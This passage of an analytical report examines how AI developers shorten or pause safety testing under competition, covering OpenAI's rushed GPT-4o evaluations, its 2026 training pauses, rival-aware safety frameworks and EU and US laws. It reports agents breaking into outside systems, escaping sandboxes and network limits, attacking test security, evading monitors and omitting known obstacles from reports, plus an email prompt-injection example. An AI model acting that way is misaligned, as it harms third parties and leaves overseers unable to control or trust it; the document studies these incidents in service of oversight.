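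Amazon's testing of Nova is better documented. In 2025 it evaluated Nova Premier, then its most capable model, under its new policy on dangerous capabilities. The evaluation covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Amazon used automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release, made it available in April and published a paper on the evaluation in July.

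These tests cannot explain the delay of Alexa+, because Amazon showed the new Alexa more than a year before it announced the first Nova models. Nova Premier was also not among the strongest models of its time, and weaker models pass such tests more easily.

### When the model comes from another company

By July 2025 Apple was evaluating models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as replacements for its own. In January 2026 it chose Google, and the two companies announced in a joint statement that the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple gave capability as its reason, and the only protection the two companies mentioned was privacy.

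Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google offers to its customers. Apple has five models, and Subramanya said that it had refined four of them using Gemini's outputs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This technique, called distillation, trains one model to imitate a stronger one. The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and agent tasks on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Subramanya described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models".

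When a company buys a model, the supplier usually tests the model and the buyer tests the product. This division makes sense because the supplier knows how it trained the model and can retrain it, while only the buyer knows what the model will be able to read and do on a customer's phone. In principle, two companies therefore review the model independently.

The supplier's results apply only to the version it tested. Google has published reports on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, but Apple's customers use neither. A distilled model could learn much of what Gemini knows about chemistry but be less reliable at refusing to share it, and it doesn't include Google's filters. This is probably a minor worry for Apple's smallest model, which runs on a phone. But AFM 3 Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Gemini, so if Google thinks Gemini needs testing for help with weapons and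 cyberattacks, AFM 3 Cloud Pro needs it too.

Nearly all the testing Apple described in its overview of the new models concerned quality. For example, human graders preferred the main server model's answers to its predecessor's on 64.7 percent of prompts and the predecessor's on 8.7 percent. For safety, Apple listed filters for each language and red teaming refined by native speakers, which is more than many companies do outside English. It reported "significant progress" on safety but gave no figures, did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, and promised a technical report later that summer. Apple's earlier report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), had described similar safeguards, with content filtering and evaluation by locale. Google may have tested the shared foundation privately, but the joint statement did not assign that testing to either company.

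Dividing the work between Apple and Google can make it unclear who is responsible for a security failure. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements, and Siri AI might follow them. Google could say that it never decided to let a model read people's email, while Apple could say that the weakness came from a model it did not train alone. A company that built both the model and the assistant could not shift responsibility to another developer.

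Apple should be accountable for how Siri AI behaves, since it chose the supplier and the launch date. It can also make Siri AI ask before sending anything, without Google's help. Amazon should likewise be accountable for its assistant. Anthropic tests Claude and Amazon tests Nova, but someone still has to test how the two models behave together in a home where the assistant can control a smart lock on the front door.

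Apple has handled the division much better on privacy, where it requires proof that a server in Google's data centres is running approved software before sending it a request. For the parts that could leak personal data, this proof has to rest on at least two independent vendors, according to 9to5Mac (2026), so one compromised supplier should not be enough to expose that data. Apple also says outside experts can check its privacy claims at any time, but it has offered them no comparable way to check whether AFM 3 Cloud Pro would help someone plan a cyberattack.

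## OpenAI: shorter testing, then pauses

Apple and Amazon could release their assistants late because people kept buying iPhones and ordering parcels, but OpenAI had no older business to rely on. As Google and others caught up with ChatGPT, they put OpenAI under the same pressure it had put on them in 2022. The most specific public evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI's models.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

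OpenAI had GPT-4 in some form for months before it released the model on 14 March 2023. Microsoft has admitted mixing results from an early version into Bing in 2022, at least ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review by the safety board that the company shared with Microsoft.

OpenAI spent much less time testing GPT-4o. The model was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May 2024, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal also ran. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch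 party before testing began.

The party proves little, since most companies plan a launch before they finish every check. The single week of testing is better evidence, because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it. This person, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

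The team had prepared fairly well for a short schedule. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch date and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed on a fallback with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good plan because managers could reject the new version and still launch on time. Despite these preparations, the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

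Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process". Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, had withheld some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

Nobody in the article claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and employees had expected it to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought the first time it mattered. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, had also noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February, so he must have been talking about earlier products.

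### Days instead of months, and a missing safety report

In April 2025 journalists reported that OpenAI now gave its testers days for work that had once taken months. If they were right, the extra time that Held had promised lasted less than a year. The comparison is imprecise, though, because it may leave out work on earlier versions, and a small upgrade needs less testing than a model like GPT-4. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, responded that AI companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners on safety".

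That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although it had published one for earlier models of this kind, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. OpenAI pointed to its framework, which focuses on severe harms, and to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's best, a group that did not include GPT-4.1.

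The policy makes sense for the most serious risks. If a model can do nothing more dangerous than models already on sale, a long study of whether it helps with bioweapons would probably waste effort. But a system card also describes ordinary faults for customers, and a model can have those without being at the frontier.

SplxAI, a company that red teams AI systems, tested for such faults with a financial advice chatbot, using 11 security rules it had already used with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The test was somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had said the new model needed more explicit instructions. SplxAI got better results when it followed OpenAI's advice and wrote new instructions from scratch, but this took four to five hours. Many businesses would have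 kept their old instructions, and a short safety report on launch day could have warned them.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether models like GPT-4.1 need such testing. He also thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

OpenAI also narrowed its safety review in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company assesses under the framework. OpenAI said it would address political manipulation through rules for users and investigations of misuse, so most of that work now happens after release.

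### Can automated tests make up for lost time?

A company can argue, with some justification, that a shorter schedule is enough because automated tests do more in less time. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. Within days, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that might have taken a human team months to find.

But faster testing is useful only if the test is the right one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company measured the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score mostly means that the test has become too easy. OpenAI also worried that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version with 20 recently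 disclosed flaws.

OpenAI then brought in experts, who had Astra attack a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI relied on both the automated tests and the expert testing when it concluded that Astra had reached the highest level of danger in its framework. The automated tests alone would have shown that Astra was very good, but not how good.

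OpenAI wrote another useful test only after some of its agents had misbehaved that July. The test gave a model very hard or impossible hacking exercises and checked whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. A test like this is quick to run once someone has thought of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs when tested without its production safeguards.

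Astra made no such attempts, which OpenAI gave as one reason for calling it the company's most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, using a different test, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results can be correct, because a developer can train away the behaviour behind one incident and leave a similar one in place. That risk is a good reason to keep outside testers in the schedule, even though they are slower.

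### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. In a memo, he moved resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including its advertising plans. He also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, which he said had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations.

As Goldman reported, ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini, with 800 million a week against 650 million a month. But OpenAI was spending heavily and counting on raising another $100 billion. Delaying advertisements meant giving up income for a while, so Altman evidently feared losing users more than losing money.

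The memo's effect on safety testing is unknown, and Goldman's account does not mention testing. Since the new model was due within days, OpenAI had presumably planned it before the code red. The testers may have almost finished by then, or they may have lost their last few weeks. There is evidence of what Google's reviewers were told during its emergency. Without similar evidence from OpenAI, the code red is evidence of commercial pressure but not of weaker review.

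### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed down in 2026, although its record in 2024 and 2025 had given people little reason to believe Altman's old promise to take less risk with more powerful models. In July 2026, agents it was testing exceeded their permitted scope and broke into other companies' systems.

| What OpenAI held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
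| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Models often use tools and run code at this stage, so a capable one can do damage long before its release, and a pre-launch review comes too late to prevent it.

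OpenAI's Astra model, which was not involved in the July incident, gave the company a second reason to slow down. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the training pause on 18 August. By then OpenAI had started isolating its research environments more strictly and monitoring far more of its training. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Altman told TIME that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum",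 and Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the slowdown, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra came out in early September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI published the card less than four weeks after its warning about Astra. That is still nearly four times as long as the week for GPT-4o's evaluations, and OpenAI must have started testing Astra before the warning.

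The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Either the staff missed that deadline, or the system did not classify an agent reaching the internet as serious enough.

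#### Has the September pause ended?

OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, it cut off the models' internet access and let other agents attack the research environments. Those agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort, and the models are getting better at creating one.

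OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess the risk of losing control of AI, described weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Still, OpenAI had let outsiders review its systems and publish their findings, which is more than most of its competitors have done.

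Around the time of the restart, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July incident. The three alleged that OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

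Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. The three could have broken a rule that the company seldom enforces, in which case both sides would be telling the truth. The effect on other staff may not depend on who is right, because an employee who considers discussing a risk with METR will remember what happened to Balesni.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at telling users honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, called this a "trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

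GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often on hard tasks. An agent that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also keep trying after it reaches something it has no permission to touch. In some cases the model used outside tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

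OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of working review than either pause. Nobody outside the company had used the model, and it was not involved in the September incident. OpenAI found the faults in its own tests, weeks before the planned launch, and cancelled the flagship product the day before its annual developer conference. Outsiders know the reasons only because an executive chose to explain them to The Wall Street Journal.

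Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its system card on the same day. OpenAI reported in the card that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quoted OpenAI's findings that the new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. He praised the company for reporting the problems plainly but did not think it had a plan to fix the monitoring.

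GPT-6.2, the replacement, still had a milder form of one fault that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may well have improved on GPT-6.1, and every model has some faults. But OpenAI has not published a minimum standard of honesty for its models, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard used in September or a lower one.

OpenAI also had more reason to hurry by then. Anthropic had released its new flagship on 9 November, and Google launched three Gemini models between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic was also days away from selling shares to the public. It would have been easier for OpenAI to be strict in October, though the timing doesn't show that it lowered its standard.

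### Why OpenAI could afford to slow down

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had not made pausing easier. When OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Having a rule in advance helped. Under the 2025 framework, a model with "high" dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, while a "critical" one needs them during development too. Once OpenAI said that Astra might be critical, any manager who wanted to continue at full speed would have had to ignore a published policy. But OpenAI also had a framework when it rushed GPT-4o's tests, so a rule alone is not enough. Only employees knew about the rushed tests in 2024, whereas by 2026 the company had broken into other people's systems and the White House was following its plans. OpenAI eventually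 had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Continuing as before would have been embarrassing, and possibly expensive in court.

Rejecting a model is also much easier when a company can launch a different one that week. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September, two days into the second pause. On 29 September, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. The fallback plan for GPT-4o had worked on the same principle.

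With GPT-6.1 Astra, caution mostly served OpenAI's commercial interest. Even customers who don't care about AI safety would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that served its users well and endangered only people who don't use it would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitment to caution.

OpenAI could also absorb the delays. The longest hold on a training run that it has disclosed lasted weeks, and by November investors were discussing a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would hold back a model for six months while Anthropic took its customers. Its framework might require that one day, but OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and said in August that it would.

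## Company policies that mention rivals, and outside rules

OpenAI added a passage about rivals when it rewrote its frontier safety framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Most large developers now have such a framework, and several take competitors into account, usually less openly than OpenAI does.

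METR, one of the two organisations that later reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, proposed such policies in 2023. In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other developers made voluntary commitments on frontier safety, and many of the policies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve policies. Companies often revise their policies. Google DeepMind lists four versions of Google's policy between May 2024 and April 2026.

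### What triggers testing, and who decides

Google tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google runs lighter checks to see whether a version's abilities have changed. But people have to judge whether the change matters, and they may be in a hurry if the new version is a response to a competitor.

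If a model has reached a threshold, Google can release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this body, though the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind is an obvious candidate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the governance section "thin" and criticised the policy for relying on internal judgement.

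Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) largely leaves it to legislators to decide which models need testing. Microsoft tests every model that falls under the frontier rules of the European Union, California or New York. It also tests any model, its own or another developer's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It runs the tests at four points between early training and release, and then at least every six months. Each model first takes general benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and coding. Only models that do very well are examined more closely for serious dangers, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

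This is a good design for a company under pressure because no manager can decide that a model covered by the law is too minor to test. The weak point is the step between the two rounds of testing, since a model could be mediocre at mathematics and still be useful to someone planning an attack. Microsoft says it wants to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests.

Senior executives at Microsoft make the final decision on dangerous models, as they do at other companies. But internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so a product manager can't skip outside evaluation just to save time.

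Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers a model if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, or is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's earlier models or the best models available. Alexandr Wang and the director of alignment and risk make the decisions, but the director works under Wang's supervision, so they are not independent checks on each other.

Meta is unusual in publishing some of its pass marks. For example, a sufficiently capable model should score at most 50 percent on a test of harmful behaviour by agents. Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on what appears to be the same test, and Meta published the limit at about the same time as the model. Outsiders can learn little from this narrow pass about what Meta would do with a model that failed. Still, publishing the limit makes it harder for Meta to relax it quietly later.

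Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires tests before deployment to check whether a model crosses what Amazon calls Critical Capability Thresholds. If a model crosses one, Amazon must add safeguards or hold back its release.

At OpenAI, "high" and "critical" levels of dangerous ability trigger the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, said the policy "isn’t much of a commitment". It criticised the framework for saying little about how much assurance OpenAI needed, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to critical abilities. Sixteen months after publishing that version, OpenAI had a model that might have critical abilities.

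### How the policies treat rivals

Before OpenAI relaxes anything under its clause, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a statement by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

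Google says it may adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. It also considers what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse make its risk acceptable. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google has not promised to disclose when this comparison decides a case, so people outside the company might not know that a rival's weak safeguards had helped a Gemini model pass review.

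Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. This is narrower than Google's rule, which covers any public model. It is also easier to defend, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous ability once people have copied a model's weights, whereas the developer of a hosted model might fix it the following week. Microsoft still promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, with no exception for rivals.

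Under its framework, Meta compares its models with others to predict what its own might be able to do, but it may not weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. The baseline is what attackers could achieve without general-purpose AI, so a dangerous model from another company doesn't loosen the standard. The April 2026 version is stricter on this point than the one before. Under the old version, a model reached the high or critical level mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta could have argued that a capability was not unique once a competitor sold it too. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one.

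The same revision made the required responses at those levels less strict. Meta records in its change log that it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. More models are likely to reach the thresholds, but reaching one no longer automatically requires Meta to stop. The old wording may have been unrealistic, since a company that has spent billions on a model will look for a way to make it safe enough to release.

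#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known pledge by a company to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

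An earlier version of Anthropic's policy already included an exception that allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's new condition goes further than OpenAI's, which applies only when a rival has released something dangerous without proper safeguards. As Semafor describes it, Anthropic is released from its promise to pause if a rival is close behind, even if that rival is extremely careful. Several laboratories now take turns in the lead, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but its customers and competitors can no longer count on it.

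### A two-company example

The argument for such clauses is that restraint by one company may not make anyone safer. If company B already sells a model that helps amateurs build a weapon, an amateur whom company A turns away can go to B, so A loses customers without protecting the public. Google makes a related argument about the theft of model weights. It says its recommended security levels would be of limited use unless the whole field adopted them, presumably because a thief can steal from the least protected laboratory.

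The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. In the invented figures below, a model without safeguards causes 10 units of harm a year and a model with safeguards causes 1. Company B has released its model without safeguards, and company A has to decide what to do with an equally capable one.

| Kind of harm | A keeps its safeguards | A drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need a model's help, and either model will do | 10 | 10 |
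| Each company's agents cause accidents of their own | 11 | 20 |

In the first row, A's safeguards achieve nothing, because every attacker uses B's model. In the second, they prevent nearly half the harm. A's agent can delete a customer's files or break into another company's server however careless B is. Google seems to recognise the difference. It takes rivals' models into account when it judges safeguards against misuse. For models that might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research, it considers rivals' models only when deciding how well to protect the weights.

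Even the first row is too favourable to A, because it assumes that attackers know about B's model and can use it equally well, and that B never fixes it. Suppose press pressure leads B to add safeguards after a month. If A has kept its own, the harm falls from 10 to about 1. If A has dropped them, attackers switch to A's model and B's safeguards don't reduce the harm, so B might reasonably see little point in adding them.

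The main objection to clauses on rivals is that each company can cite the other to justify weakening its safeguards. Suppose companies A and B both start with safeguards that block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and B then releases a model that blocks only 80 percent. If A's policy lets it take rivals into account with no further conditions, A can drop to 80 percent as well, or to 78 and call the difference small. B can then use A's 78 percent to justify its next cut.

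OpenAI's condition would prevent this, at least on paper. A has to stay more protective than B, so it might drop to 85. A is still stricter than B, so B can't use A as an excuse to go lower, and the decline ends.

But it ends only if the companies agree on the measurements. Company A might test both models and find that its own blocks 85 percent and B's blocks 80, while B, using different questions, finds that its own blocks 88 percent and A's blocks 82. Each would sincerely believe that it was the more careful company and had room to relax. Meta's comparison of refusals by Muse Spark and rival models had much the same problem.

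Writing down an exception for rivals still has some merit, because a company with an absolute promise may abandon it altogether when it becomes hard to keep. A clause that requires a public announcement and a minimum level of protection might last longer, but Anthropic's policy already had an exception for rivals when the company dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI's clause, which requires both, is better than Google's, but under either policy the company that wants to launch also decides whether its rival has been careless. An outside tester with access to both companies' models would be a much better judge.

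### What the law requires at release

Some duties apply whatever a competitor does, and the broadest are in the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, a developer offering a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how the model works, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike the commitments in most company policies, the duty to reduce serious risks is a legal one, so a developer can't escape it by revising its own policy.

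The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google or Microsoft, 3 percent would be billions of dollars, enough to matter even compared with the profits from an early launch. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so any withdrawal would come after people had started using the model.

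A voluntary EU code of practice explains how developers can meet their legal duties. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they release the model. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or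 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer covered by the strictest rules.

California's SB 53 directly addresses late model cards. Google published no model card when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025. That would be hard to defend under the law today, although the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies. The law requires less than a full report. Meta described its results for Muse Spark in a launch-day post, weeks before the date on its detailed report, and such a summary may be enough.

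OpenAI now has a separate document for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the danger that a model used inside the company could get around human oversight. When announcing the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The separation is understandable, since a company may be more willing to promise extra precautions if a regulator can't fine it for missing one, but it may also make the most ambitious promises the hardest to enforce.

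New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, which emphasises publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

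Illinois also has a law on audits of frontier developers. An audit could fill a gap in the other American laws, because a regulator can't tell from a company's framework and release report whether staff did what the documents describe. But if an audit checks only compliance, a company could pass by following a weak policy.

#### What the law leaves to companies

None of these laws sets a minimum testing time, though the EU's code of practice asks for adequate time and resources. OpenAI could have published every document that California now requires and still fitted GPT-4o's evaluations into a single week. If California's law had been in force in 2024, readers might have learned the test results but not that the testers felt rushed.

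The laws also don't require a government licence before release, or give a company's safety staff the power to block a release. A chief AI officer can therefore still judge the model he is responsible for delivering. Google could move its responsibility team into its lobbying division without asking a regulator.

The American laws also mostly leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer. A company in California has to describe its thresholds and stick to them, but it may choose them and include a clause on rivals. If it changes the framework in an important way, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By following these rules, a company could legally relax its safeguards because of a competitor. The public would learn of the change, perhaps some weeks after the launch.

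Disclosure rules relieve some competitive pressure. If Google knows that OpenAI must publish a report on launch day, it can publish its own without worrying that OpenAI will gain time by skipping this step. Such rules work best for precautions that take a few days. They help much less with a six-month delay, because a company that waits that long still can't be sure its rivals will wait too.

### Calls to slow down together

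The most prominent attempt to solve this problem came from one of the competitors, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He proposed that AI companies host embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries seek to cooperate.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei promised third-party evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. Demis Hassabis of Google wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through, and he made no pledge. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

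Employee-level access could be more useful than another round of testing before launch. An evaluator who receives a finished model for two weeks sees only that version and cannot tell whether the developer shortened the schedule. Someone inside the company can follow the work from the start and notice when a planned test is dropped. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found during their trial review at OpenAI illustrate what such access can uncover.

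The pledge doesn't let evaluators stop a release, though, and its value depends largely on whether they can publish what they find. They would also depend on the company for access, as employees depend on it for their jobs. Within weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI's firing of three safety employees raised doubts about whether it would keep working with METR.

Anthropic could carry out the first step, embedding evaluators, by itself because it doesn't slow its models down much. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law, even if their motives are good. Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination altogether, so Meta would have been free to continue while the others waited.

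#### The White House accord

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

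Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier that each lab should be responsible for its own pace. The two positions are compatible because the accord covers how a company checks itself and doesn't require anyone to slow down. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were not among the six signatories, although all three build models and sell assistants to the public.

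An external auditor who reports to a board committee could still help at a company like Meta, where the same executive builds the models and judges their risks, but how much would depend on what the auditor examines. Financial auditors can use detailed accounting standards that companies didn't write for themselves, whereas an AI auditor would have to start with each company's own framework, including any provisions about rivals.

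### The planned standards body

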